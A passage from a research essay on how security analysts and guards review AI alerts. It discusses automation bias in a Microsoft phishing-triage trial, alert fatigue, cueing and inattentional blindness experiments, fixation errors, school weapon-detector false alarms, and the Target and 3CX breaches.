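| Analysts who don't see it | 20 | 4 | 300 | 35 hours |

(Bono's table gives the time per email in seconds, but his totals only make sense if the unit is minutes.)

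Analysts recover 13 of 24 threats in this review, more than half, though Bono calls the benefit minimal. But analysts who see the verdict spend about two hours for each threat they recover, and they wrongly flag about nine harmless emails along the way. Reading the 120 emails the agent flagged would take them only about five hours.

Ignoring the time it takes, this review is worthwhile if a missed threat is more than about nine times as bad as a false alarm. Hiding the AI's verdict catches another seven threats but adds 180 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 26 times as bad. Bono's pay scheme gave four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one point for correctly identifying a harmless email. At that ratio, it is best for nobody to read the cleared emails. A company would probably choose a much higher ratio if it expected one successful phishing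 email to give an intruder access to its payroll system.

Both recovery figures may be too high, because the planted mistakes were threats that the agent had recognized. Emails that the agent actually misses may also be harder for people to recognize, so a second reader might recover fewer of them.

If nobody reads the emails the AI clears, the team can't tell how many threats are getting through. Microsoft could estimate its agent's accuracy at 80% only because it had checked the verdicts on large samples. An attacker who finds a message that the agent clears can also keep using it, because no analyst will see it unless something else goes wrong.

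The trial partly supports Bono, since it gives a good reason not to have analysts reread every cleared email with the verdict visible. But it doesn't justify leaving all cleared emails unread. The control group's results suggest that analysts who review a sample should judge each email before seeing the agent's decision.

### When almost nothing is a real threat

A fifth of the emails in the trial were malicious, compared with fewer than 3% of the 880 cleared emails in the example. People are worse at spotting threats they rarely see.

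In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave participants 300 emails to handle in a simulated clerical job. Depending on the group, 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell roughly logarithmically as attacks became rarer. On a logarithmic curve, halving the rate lowers accuracy by about the same amount whether it starts at 20% or at 2%.

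The two researchers call this a "prevalence paradox". A better filter leaves fewer attacks for people to find, which makes them more likely to miss the ones that remain. The filter can still be well worth having, since far fewer attacks reach anyone. But a company shouldn't assume that its staff will catch the remaining attacks as reliably as they did when attacks were more common.

A similar experiment on network alerts found no clear loss of detection. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), Layman and Roden asked volunteers, most of them students, to act as junior analysts. The alerts flagged "impossible travel", such as one account logging in from Seattle and then from Moscow less than two hours later. Many of these alerts have innocent causes, like a VPN that disguises the user's location. The volunteers had a written guide for deciding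 which alerts to escalate.

The researchers analyzed data from 51 participants. One group saw 25 real alerts and 25 false ones, while the other saw 7 real and 43 false, a false alarm rate of 86%.

| Measure (median) | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real alerts escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalated alerts that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time to finish | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

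The participants who saw more false alarms worked more slowly, and a much smaller share of the alerts they escalated were real. They escalated an average of 69% of the real alerts, compared with 78% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the medians were closer together. Each participant in the group with more false alarms had only seven real alerts, so a moderate loss of detection could have gone unnoticed.

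Most of the drop from 80% to 33% occurs because the second group saw many more false alerts, though Layman and Roden treat it as a decline in the analysts' performance. If everyone in both groups escalated 80% of the real alerts and 25% of the false ones, about 76% of the first group's escalations would be real, compared with about 34% of the second group's. These figures are close to the actual results, and the proportion of all decisions that were correct was nearly the same in both groups (75% and 76% on average).

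This can't explain why the second group worked more slowly, taking about 21 seconds per alert compared with 16 in the first. The slower group may have seen too few real alerts to learn what one looked like. In an earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues, people who trained on data with many attacks later found more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than people who trained on data with few.

Neither Sawyer and Hancock nor Layman and Roden tested reviewers after years of false alarms, or even after a long shift. Layman and Roden's sessions lasted about an hour. Participants decided faster as they went on, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was due to learning or fatigue.

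### What analysts say about false alarms

Much of the evidence on alert fatigue comes from interviews. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The title comes from an analyst who said that 99% of the alerts were false but his team still had to look at them. Checking so many alerts is tedious, and the researchers warn that it can wear analysts down until they stop responding properly.

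Kokulu and colleagues had earlier found that SOC staff did not regard false positives as a major problem. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a false positive. Most of the alerts the interviewees called false had correctly matched a rule, but the activity behind them was legitimate. One SOC had a customer that sold drop-leaf tables, and each sale set off an attack alert because "drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off, because a real attack might use the same words.

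An analyst who knows about the furniture can dismiss the alert in seconds, while software without that knowledge may keep flagging it indefinitely. Such local knowledge is probably the best argument for human review. Of the 20 people surveyed, 18 agreed that detection and first analysis need a human in the loop. But the argument holds only if analysts have the local knowledge. An interviewee at one outside provider said that analysts there might never see a customer's network diagrams if the customer's security classification was too high. The same SOC wasted effort on a flood of unusual traffic from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about.

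Analysts may also pass an alert on because they're afraid to dismiss it. One engineer at an outside provider told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts raised a lot of alerts with customers to be on the safe side. A participant in Layman and Roden's experiment gave the same reason for escalating alerts that didn't look serious. This may be sensible when missing an attack could do serious harm, but it means a human reviewer won't necessarily remove the AI's false alarms.

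*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organizations, conducted between January 2025 and April 2026. As the interviewees handed more work to language models, their concern shifted from false positives to attacks their teams might miss by trusting the models too much. Most rejected language models for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analyzing incidents. They were still willing to adopt them, partly because they felt competitors left them little choice.

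### Do scores and explanations help?

Analysts can correct an AI more easily when they can see its reasoning, but a convincing explanation can also make them more likely to accept a wrong verdict. In Bono's study, the AI gave a plausible explanation for every threat it missed, and nearly half of the analysts who could see the explanations accepted its verdict.

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendations. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 alerts, four with each type of explanation. They were right 65% of the time with only a confidence display, 71% with only a written rationale, 78% when the display showed what would have changed the AI's recommendation, and 82% with a confidence bar plus an optional rationale. The difference between the last two was not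 significant.

The confidence display on its own did worst, and 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely looked into the details. Novices tended to trust the written rationales too much. Rajhans, a senior manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks, cautions that the sample was small. The accuracy figures also combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so a display could raise overall accuracy by making people more willing to follow correct advice, without helping them catch any mistakes.

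*ContextBuddy* (2025) deliberately included AI mistakes in a small experiment on network alerts. In each condition, participants saw four alerts, including one that the AI had wrongly flagged and one that it had wrongly cleared. Only one of the 13 participants had experience with intrusion detection. The wrong verdicts also had low confidence scores, which gave participants more reason to doubt them than a score of 95% would have.

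How the AI phrases a verdict may matter too. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had people sort alerts in a simulated SOC and found that participants accepted recommendations more readily when the wording was assertive. They also report that participants who met mistakes early stayed skeptical, while those who saw early successes came to accept nearly everything. These findings are plausible, but the evidence is thin. The paper includes no participant count or statistical tests. According to the paper, everyone also saw the same alerts in the same order, so differences in what participants saw early on can't explain their different behavior.

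Some researchers ask people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's, so they can count how often people switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumor cells in a sample was above or below 25%. They changed their answer to match the AI in 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, correcting a mistake 29 times and replacing a correct answer with a wrong one 38 times. Time pressure didn't make switches from a correct answer to a wrong one more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

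The 38 harmful changes are about 7% of all 560 assessments, but this figure can't be compared directly with Microsoft's 46%. The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, whereas Microsoft's figure covers only threats that the agent had wrongly cleared.

Training may protect people against bad advice without making them better at using good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public, but they seemed no more willing to accept correct advice. The experiment couldn't measure what happens when an AI raises no alert and people fail to look for a threat themselves.

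*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favorably. In Microsoft's trial, accepting and rejecting a verdict took the same effort, but in a live SOC, an analyst who disagrees may have to reopen a case and write a justification. The AI's verdict could therefore influence analysts more there than it did in the trial.

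Experts may be less prone to automation bias when they do their normal work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and other such studies found only weak effects.

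Microsoft's trial is hard to dismiss on these grounds because its participants were professionals doing a familiar kind of work, and accurate analysts earned more. However, Bono ranked them on speed multiplied by accuracy, and told the Aware group that the agent was right about 95% of the emails it called harmless. Moving quickly through those emails was a reasonable way to earn the bonus, so some of what looks like bias may have been a sensible response to the incentives. A real SOC that counts closed tickets creates much the same incentives.

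### Reviewers at the schools

Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown on December 9, 2025, after software from ZeroEyes mistook a clarinet for a gun and the company's reviewers let the alert through. ZeroEyes, like Omnilert, has its own staff check each alert before sending it to the school or the police. The company says it hires reviewers with military or law enforcement experience who are good at identifying guns.

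The picture was more misleading than the word "clarinet" suggests. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) cites a police report that describes the student wearing camouflage and a tactical vest and holding the clarinet like a shouldered rifle. He had dressed as a character from a Christmas film for a themed day at school. An officer searched classrooms and found no gunman. Dispatchers then told him the weapon was probably an instrument, and he found the student in the band room.

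ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo defended the alert, telling The Washington Post, "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school" (*A school locked down after AI flagged a gun*, 2025). He argued it was better to send the police than not to, and that school and police officials want an alert if there is even a fraction of a doubt. The superintendent also said the system had worked as intended, according to WKMG News 6.

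This is a reasonable defense if the reviewers' job is to stop only images that clearly show something harmless. When a miss could mean a mass shooting, a doubtful image may well be worth sending to someone. But the school then needs to know how often such alerts are false, and Jacobs points out in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that ZeroEyes has published little about that. The company told The Washington Post that it had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but without the number of false alerts over the same period, that figure doesn't show how good the reviewers are.

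The dispatchers' second look suggests that a more careful review could have caught the mistake, but accounts differ on what they looked at. The Washington Post describes a closer look at the image ZeroEyes had flagged, while WKMG News 6 refers to the school's security cameras. If the dispatchers used the same image, the reviewers had the evidence they needed. If they used other footage, the reviewers may have seen too little to catch the mistake.

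Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union offers another explanation. He told The Washington Post that when a computer reports a gun and seconds may matter, the person checking will tend to call the object a weapon. That would be automation bias, whereas Alaimo describes a deliberate preference for caution. The clarinet incident fits both explanations. To tell them apart, someone would have to show reviewers the same images with and without the AI's verdict, as Bono did with emails.

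Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania had been testing an AI system from CurvePoint that looks for concealed weapons by measuring how people and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector after it keeps mistaking everyday* (2026) reported in November that the school had deactivated the system, which had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs.

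The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, and Superintendent Mark Holtzman said the system was nowhere near that. But accuracy is a poor target when weapons are this rare, because a detector that never raised an alert would score almost 100%. Separate limits for false alarms and missed weapons would be more useful.

CurvePoint's chief executive said that Hempfield was a test site, not an operational deployment, and CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system* describes the decision as a delay. The test appears to have served its purpose, because the school kept its existing walk-through detector and staff found out that the new system was unreliable before they had to depend on it.

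Pinellas County, Florida, tried walk-through weapon detectors at two high schools in April 2026 and ended the pilot after 10 days, several weeks early. The superintendent said he wanted to avoid disrupting exams. FOX 13's *Pinellas County high schools halt weapon detector pilot program after long lines* also reports frequent false alarms from laptops, scissors and water bottles. Students said staff sometimes turned the detectors off to keep the lines moving, and one mother said students had stopped bringing their school computers.

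## Why does one alert make people miss other things?

One alert can make people miss other events by holding their attention in one place, as happened to the second guard at the freight depot. It can also give them a first explanation that they then fit later evidence to, as happened to the third guard. Visual search experiments support the first mechanism, although the size of the effect varies a good deal. The evidence for the second comes largely from studies of accidents. Few experiments have tested either mechanism on security analysts.

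### What a cue saves the searcher from looking at

A cue is anything that marks where to look, such as an arrow or the highlighted object in a gun detection alert. Without a cue, people who search for something that resembles its surroundings tend to check one object at a time, and on average they find the target about halfway through. Warden, Wickens and colleagues, in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, write the average search time as:

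search time = a + n × T / 2

Here n is the number of other objects, T is the time it takes to check one of them, and a is the time it takes to confirm and report the target. They estimated a at 4.6 seconds and T at 0.33 seconds from an earlier experiment in their laboratory. With those values, an unaided searcher in a room with 48 objects would check about 24 of them and take about 12 seconds. With a perfect cue, the searcher checks only one object, so the search takes a + T, or about five seconds.

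The searcher saves seven seconds by not looking at about 23 other objects. If one of those objects is a second threat, an unaided searcher has roughly an even chance of finding it before the first, while a searcher who goes straight to the cued object has almost no chance. Searchers are therefore likely to miss some other threats whenever a cue works well, even if their attention is normal.

### A nuclear device beside a tank

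Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested how cues affect the detection of other targets. Their 16 participants, half of them military, sat in a room with images of hilly terrain on the walls and searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines. Special glasses added the symbols that a helmet display would show. An arrow always pointed toward a tank and turned into a marker once the tank came into view. Soldiers never had an arrow, and land mines had one half the time.

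One scene in ten also contained a nuclear device, which never had an arrow. The researchers gave it more contrast with the background than the other targets had, and always placed it within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. They told participants that reporting the device took priority over everything else.

Participants found nearly all the tanks and soldiers, and the arrows made them much faster at finding land mines. But they reported only 53% of the nuclear devices that appeared near a tank with an arrow, compared with 72% of those near a soldier without one. Military and civilian participants showed the same pattern.

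The arrow led participants toward the device, to within 15 degrees of it. Those who found the device beside a tank found it sooner than those who found it beside a soldier.

However, each scene ended as soon as the participant reported one object. Someone who reported the tank first could not then report the device, and the arrow made seeing the tank first more likely. Part of the 19-point gap may therefore come from scenes ending early. Tanks and soldiers also look different, so the arrow was not the only difference between the two kinds of scene.

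The cues in this experiment never pointed to a false target. Warden and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Yeh and Wickens in which the cues were right only 85% of the time. That experiment also found that cues on a helmet display made people less likely to detect important threats that had no cue.

### Later experiments found a smaller effect

Warden (2024) ran three similar experiments for a doctoral dissertation, *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*. The first used a desktop screen, the second an augmented reality headset, and the third a virtual scene that people moved through. In each, participants searched for a routine target, which sometimes had a cue, and a rarer but more important target, which never did.

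The cues greatly reduced errors on routine targets, by 21 to 45 percentage points in the virtual scene (95% confidence interval). In all three experiments, participants missed the important target somewhat more often when the routine target had a cue, but the difference was never statistically significant. In the combined data from 119 participants, the estimated change ranged from one percentage point fewer misses to ten more.

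Warden suggests that the result in the virtual scene may not have reached significance because few trials included the important target. That may be right, but the combined range also makes a loss as large as 19 points unlikely in these tasks. The 1998 figure was also imprecise, since the statistics Yeh and colleagues report imply a range of roughly 8 to 30 points. A loss of 8 to 10 points would fit both studies.

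*Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (Nicoll, 2024), a Flinders University thesis, used a task closer to a guard's work. Participants played a video game in which they watched a scene and clicked on any threats they saw. In some conditions the frequent threats had cues, but a rare kind of threat never did. Nicoll used the share of rare threats that participants missed to measure inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else.

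| Experiment | Rare threat appeared | Effect of cues on the frequent threats |
|---|---|---|
| First | Repeatedly | No clear rise in missed rare threats, but a trend in that direction |
| Second | Once | More missed rare threats, even when the cues gave no useful information |
| Third (virtual reality) | Once | Useful cues had much the same effect as before; useless cues were more like no cues |

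Participants who have already seen the rare threat know to watch for it, which may be why the first experiment showed no clear loss. A decoy attack is probably more like the second and third experiments, because few teams will have seen one before. But surprise can't fully explain the effect, because participants in the 1998 experiment knew about the nuclear device and saw it in a tenth of their scenes.

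Nicoll also explains that a weapon detector can create this problem when the instruction is as broad as "search for any weapon" and the software can't find every weapon. The operator then has to search for the threats the software marks and, without its help, for those it misses.

### Looking straight at it

People can also miss something while looking directly at it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment by Drew and colleagues in which 24 experienced radiologists searched five sets of CT scans for lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer. The last set contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, that faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

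The nodules were bright and the gorilla was dark. The radiologists may have missed the gorilla because they were ignoring dark shapes, which normally helps them find nodules. For the same reason, a guard following a man in a red jacket could overlook someone in gray at the next gate.

The study had only 24 participants, so the true share of radiologists who would miss the gorilla could be from about 63% to 95%. The gorilla also had no medical significance, so the radiologists had little reason to look for one. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five papers that tested this kind of failure in radiology, some of which used medically important findings, such as a large breast mass.

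In the gorilla experiment, the radiologists were already focused on the nodules, and no alert distracted them. The experiment is good evidence that experts can overlook something large while concentrating on a task, but it doesn't measure how much an alert adds to the problem.

Expertise may make some distractions stronger. In an experiment reported in *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, radiologists and untrained people did a simple visual task after a chest X-ray, irrelevant to the task, appeared briefly on the screen. When the X-ray showed a nodule on one side, the radiologists' attention shifted to that side, but the untrained people's did not.

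If security staff react the same way, a realistic decoy could distract an experienced analyst more than a novice. This is a guess, and the X-ray result is not fully understood. When the researchers turned the images upside down, the radiologists' attention unexpectedly shifted to the opposite side.

### Stopping after the first find

Finding one problem can make people less likely to find the next. The review of inattentional blindness in medicine cites work by Berbaum and colleagues in which radiologists who noticed one abnormality were less likely to notice others in the same image. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search". They may stop looking, as the name implies, but they may also continue less carefully or look only for more of what they have just found.

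*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* discusses the related problem of incidental findings, which are signs of illness that may matter but are not what the doctor was looking for, such as a lung nodule in a patient being checked for pneumonia. Radiologists train to spot them, and their employers usually expect them to report what they find. An analyst who notices an unfamiliar administrator account while investigating a phishing email has also made an incidental finding. But the ticket covers only the email, and a SOC that counts closed tickets gives the analyst little reason to pursue the account.

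Stopping the search after one finding can be sensible if a second problem is unlikely. But in a break-in, finding one compromised machine makes it more likely that there are others, because an intruder can use the first to try to reach them.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a second machine is compromised, and missing it would lead to 1,000 hours of recovery work. Another hour of searching is worthwhile if it has more than a 2% chance of finding a second compromised machine when one exists (0.05 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 1 hour). An analyst who stops because the ticket is complete probably hasn't weighed the extra search time against the recovery work it could prevent.

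### When the first explanation takes over

People can notice every new piece of evidence and still fit it to what they already believe. Suppose an alert reveals cryptocurrency mining software on a company's web server. The analyst thinks there is a 95% chance that the intruder only wants to mine cryptocurrency and a 5% chance the mining is part of a larger break-in.

Over the next two hours, the analyst finds a new administrator account, a nighttime login to a file server and an unusually large upload. Each finding is three times as likely in a larger break-in as in a case of mining alone, and the findings are otherwise independent. The chance of a larger break-in then depends on how the analyst treats them:

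| Evidence so far | Gives each finding its full weight (3) | Gives each finding too little weight (1.5) | Explains each finding away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining alert | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| New administrator account | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| Nighttime login | 32% | 11% | 5% |
| Large upload | 59% | 15% | 5% |

The middle column resembles anchoring, in which people adjust a first judgment in the right direction but not far enough. The last column shows a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence for an existing view or to interpret new evidence as supporting it. An analyst who searches the logs only for the names of mining programs also shows this bias, because that search is unlikely to turn up anything else.

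An analyst can explain the findings away without making an obvious mistake at any step. Someone who installs mining software could well create an account, so the account doesn't rule out an attack limited to mining. But the analyst also needs to consider how much more likely the account would be in a larger break-in, and to keep that evidence in mind when judging the next finding.

### Three types of fixation error

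In 1990, Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described three ways in which the operators of complex systems fail to correct a wrong view of the situation. The security examples here are invented:

- "This and nothing else": people keep one explanation and fit everything to it. A hospital team finds ransomware, software that locks files for payment, on one computer. It assumes that strange database activity that night is the same ransomware looking for files to lock, while a second intruder copies patient records.
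- "Everything but this": people consider many explanations but never the right one. An administrator's account downloads thousands of files at 3 a.m. The team checks for a faulty backup, a stolen password and an infected laptop, but never considers that the administrator, a trusted colleague, is stealing the files.
- "Everything is fine": people explain away signs that there is any problem at all. A museum guard blames a door alarm on the wind, a dark camera on maintenance and a colleague's silence on a flat radio battery.

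The third guard at the depot made the first type of error. A team that makes the second type keeps proposing new ideas, so it may look open-minded, and asking it for more ideas won't necessarily help.

Assuming that everything is fine may be the most natural error in a SOC. If 99% of alerts are false, an analyst who assumes an alert is harmless will be right 99 times out of 100, and each correct dismissal makes the next one seem more reasonable.

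These categories describe how people get stuck, but they don't show how often it happens or whether an alert caused it. Fixation is also hard to identify fairly after an incident. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook describe a study in which anesthesiologists judged the same care more harshly when they knew the patient had been harmed. They also describe experiments by Fischhoff in which people who knew an event's outcome overestimated how predictable it had been, even after being warned about this tendency.

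When a team keeps to one explanation, an investigator may therefore call it good judgment or fixation depending on whether the explanation turns out to be right. If the climber really had cut the camera cable, the third guard would have seemed perceptive.

Woods and Cook recommend starting from what the people involved knew at the time. Their term "local rationality" means that people usually act sensibly given the information they have noticed, the knowledge that comes to mind and the goals they are trying to balance. The third guard knew about the man on the fence and was busy phoning the police. To show that he was fixated, an investigator would need evidence that he had seen enough to doubt his explanation.

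### Testing analysts' first impressions

A simple way to test the effect of first impressions would be to give two groups of analysts the same evidence in different orders. If the order didn't change what the evidence meant, both groups should reach the same conclusion on average.

A good test of anchoring would show each analyst a number and tell them it was random. Showing one group a confidence score of 91% and the other a score of 40% would not be enough, because the score is itself evidence and would give the groups good reason to disagree.

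Experiments of this kind on security analysts seem scarce. Microsoft's email trial comes closest, because analysts who saw the agent's "harmless" verdict missed more of the threats it had wrongly cleared. But they had all the evidence about each email at once, so the trial can't show whether they would have changed their minds if new evidence had arrived later.

*LLMs in Cybersecurity* (2025) uses an exploratory focus group to compare people who make security decisions alone with people who have help from a language model. It looks at their accuracy, independence and reliance on the model, and uses a questionnaire to measure their resilience. This comparison can show whether the model's help changes decisions. To measure the effect of a first impression, the researchers would also have to vary what participants saw first.

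First impressions can also make analysts trust an AI too little. Analysts who see a tool make early mistakes may still distrust it after it has improved, and could then dismiss a correct alert that would have revealed the wider attack. Malamas and Koutras offer only weak evidence that this happens.

### Time pressure, workload and the screen

Time pressure should make people miss more, because they have less time to look. At 0.33 seconds per object, a guard could check about 30 objects in ten seconds but only 15 in five. The effect of time pressure on judgment is less clear, and the pathology experiment described earlier gave mixed results.

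While they searched, Yeh and colleagues' participants also had to watch a bar on the display and press a button within five seconds of its passing a mark. The arrows did not affect how well they did this, but the researchers suspected that the task was too easy to reveal any effect. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about a guard who is following a suspect, talking on the radio and watching 20 cameras.

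A guard in that position may have more to do than one person can manage. Woods and Cook describe this as an imbalance between the work's demands and the resources available to meet them. They add that working together can become harder as the pace increases. At the depot, the guard phoning the police had less time to compare what the others could see.

There is better evidence that screen design matters. Woods and Cook write that military investigators in 1947 blamed pilots for a series of crashes. Fitts and Jones then found that the cockpit layout often led pilots to misread instruments or operate the wrong control, especially when they were busy.

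Clutter reduces how much a person can take in at a glance. Yeh and colleagues cite an experiment by Rohaly and Karsh in which a crowded display narrowed the area people could use from 30 degrees wide to 10 or less. If the area shrinks equally in every direction, people take in only about a ninth as much of the screen. The position of information also affects how quickly people find things. Warden found that moving a small map from the center of the view to 20 degrees below it reduced the average search time from 11.7 seconds to 10.5.

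Guards can also miss a change that happens while they are looking elsewhere. A camera going dark may be easy to notice as it happens, but a minute later its black picture looks the same as that of a camera that has been off all night. A display that records when each camera failed would at least let the guard find out later.

A cue that works well can be harder to question. Warden and colleagues asked 56 people to find objects in a room using an arrow, a small map or a picture of the target. For one group, the cue was wrong 17% of the time. People followed wrong cues most blindly when they were of the type that helped most when accurate.

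One possible compromise is to mark a larger area. Warden cites research by Greenwood and Parasuraman that found a small, precise cue works best when the cue is reliable, and a larger, less precise one works best when it isn't. A camera system with many false alarms might therefore highlight a corridor instead of a single object. The guard would take longer to find a real gun, but would also look at more of the corridor.

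Attaching the cue to the scene might also help, but the evidence is mixed. Participants in the 1998 experiment found more of the nuclear devices near soldiers when the display's symbols lined up with the landscape than when they stayed in fixed positions on the display. The improvement for devices near tanks wasn't statistically significant, and participants were slower to tell friendly targets from enemy ones with the aligned symbols.

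### From images to log files

The cueing experiments apply best to people who watch cameras, because a guard, like the participants, searches a scene for a threat that may disappear within seconds. But most of the participants worked alone, and the objects they missed were in the scene they were searching. At the depot, the second guard would have had to look away from the north gate to a different camera, so the guard could have been more likely to miss something than the participants were.

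Analysts in a SOC mostly read text and often work on a case for hours, whereas participants in the 1998 experiment typically took 5 to 15 seconds to find a target. A log entry that an analyst overlooks is usually still there two hours later, so the first mechanism may only delay its discovery. But a wrong explanation has much more time to take hold in those two hours. The second mechanism may therefore be the greater danger in a SOC, although the experiments are mainly about the first.

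An experiment that puts everything on one screen also leaves out the analysts who miss a pattern because the other alerts never reached them.

The nuclear device appeared in 10% of scenes, far more often than real attacks appear among a SOC's alerts. Analysts may therefore miss more than the participants did, with or without a distracting alert.

Few researchers have studied inattentional blindness in written material. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) asked doctors to interpret four written radiology reports. One of the reports contained either a medical finding in the wrong place or a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and the researchers recorded how many doctors noticed it. Researchers could run a similar experiment by hiding an out-of-place entry in a log, although four short reports are very different from a night's worth of logs.

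The most direct evidence from security work comes from Microsoft's trial, which found that an AI's verdict can influence how professionals judge the item it is attached to. The Prophet Security survey suggests that teams miss alerts that matter, but it doesn't show whether they were focused on a more dramatic alert at the time. Neither source shows that an alert about one machine makes analysts less likely to notice an attack on another.

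To test this, researchers could give every analyst the same queue of alerts, with signs of a quiet break-in spread across several of them. Half the analysts, chosen at random, would also receive a dramatic but unrelated alert at the start. The researchers would compare how many analysts in each group found the break-in.

The experiment would need a lot of analysts. Suppose 72% of the group without the dramatic alert found the break-in. An 80% chance of detecting a drop of 19 percentage points, as in the 1998 experiment, would require about 100 analysts in each group. The same chance of detecting a drop of ten points, at the upper end of Warden's range, would require about 350 in each. Microsoft's trial had 167 analysts in total.

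## What do real incidents show about missed patterns and decoys?

Defenders have often missed attacks after receiving correct alerts about them, but few published accounts show that one alert kept anyone from noticing the others. A case counts as fixation only with evidence that people had access to information that should have changed their view. The 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service and the downing of an airliner by the USS Vincennes come closest to meeting this standard. Security companies and reporters have linked two bank thefts to decoys, but the public evidence is mostly about the attackers' software, with little about what the staff were looking at.

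### Target: alerts without a follow-up

In late 2013, thieves stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers. Target had not finished its own investigation, so the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) relies on press reports and outside experts to reconstruct what the company's security tools had detected.

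Around November 28, Target's Symantec antivirus software detected malicious behavior on a server. On November 30, a second product, from FireEye, raised an urgent alert about the same server, and it raised more around midnight on December 2, the day card data began leaving the network. The FireEye product could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had not allowed it to. Target's officials testified that they first learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on December 12.

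Accounts differ on what Target's security team did with the alerts. Forrester's *Target Breach* repeats a press report that analysts in Bangalore passed the alert to the security operations center in Minneapolis, which "did nothing". Fox Business' *Target Security Systems Detected Breach* reports Target's statement that its team had evaluated the activity and decided it didn't need immediate follow-up. If Target is right, its team reviewed the evidence and misjudged it.

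Neither version is evidence of fixation, because neither suggests that the team was busy with another incident or defending a rival explanation. The FireEye alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff thought analysts might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alerts often. That mistake would be a case of alert fatigue or simply poor judgment.

Two products from different companies flagged the same server within about two days, which should be stronger evidence than two alerts from the same product. But the Senate staff report doesn't establish whether any one analyst saw both alerts.

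### 3CX: customers overrule a correct alert

3CX makes internet phone software. In March 2023, attackers linked to North Korea got malicious code into an update of its desktop app, which 3CX distributed to its customers. The security company SentinelOne (2023) saw a spike in detections of the app from March 22. Its product blocked and quarantined the installers by default, so both the alert and the automatic containment were correct.

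Some customers then undid the containment. *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* (Goodin, 2023) describes the discussion on 3CX's customer forum. On March 22, a customer asked whether anyone else's security software was flagging the app. Others had the same warning, always from SentinelOne and about the same version. They soon decided that SentinelOne had made a mistake, and they created exceptions to let the app run.

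The reports continued on Tuesday, March 28. One customer, who had created the same exception as everyone else, wrote that they didn't like "defaulting to trust" at a time of supply chain attacks, in which attackers reach their victims through a supplier's product. Minutes later, a 3CX support representative joined the discussion for the first time and told customers to ask SentinelOne. When a customer suggested that 3CX ask instead, the representative replied that there were hundreds if not thousands of antivirus products and the company couldn't always contact their makers. The security company CrowdStrike reported the attack the next day.

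3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, says in CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack* that security products flagged the app quite often, so the company hadn't taken this alert very seriously. Staff uploaded the app to VirusTotal, a service that combines results from antivirus engines, and no engine flagged it. They checked again a few days later and got the same result, according to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023).

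The clean VirusTotal result was weak evidence that the app was safe, because VirusTotal's engines mostly check a file for known signs of malware, while SentinelOne had reacted to what the app did when it ran. Suppose that 99% of harmless updates pass VirusTotal, and so do 90% of malicious updates that nobody has seen before. A clean result would then multiply the odds of an attack by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, which lowers them only slightly. Uploading the same file again would add even less evidence, unless the antivirus companies had learned about the attack in the meantime.

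The customers did notice that the alerts came from many organizations over several days and involved one version of one app. But a fault in SentinelOne's product would have produced the same pattern. More reports of the same kind couldn't rule that out, so someone had to examine the update itself. The customers and 3CX each wanted the other to pursue the matter with SentinelOne.

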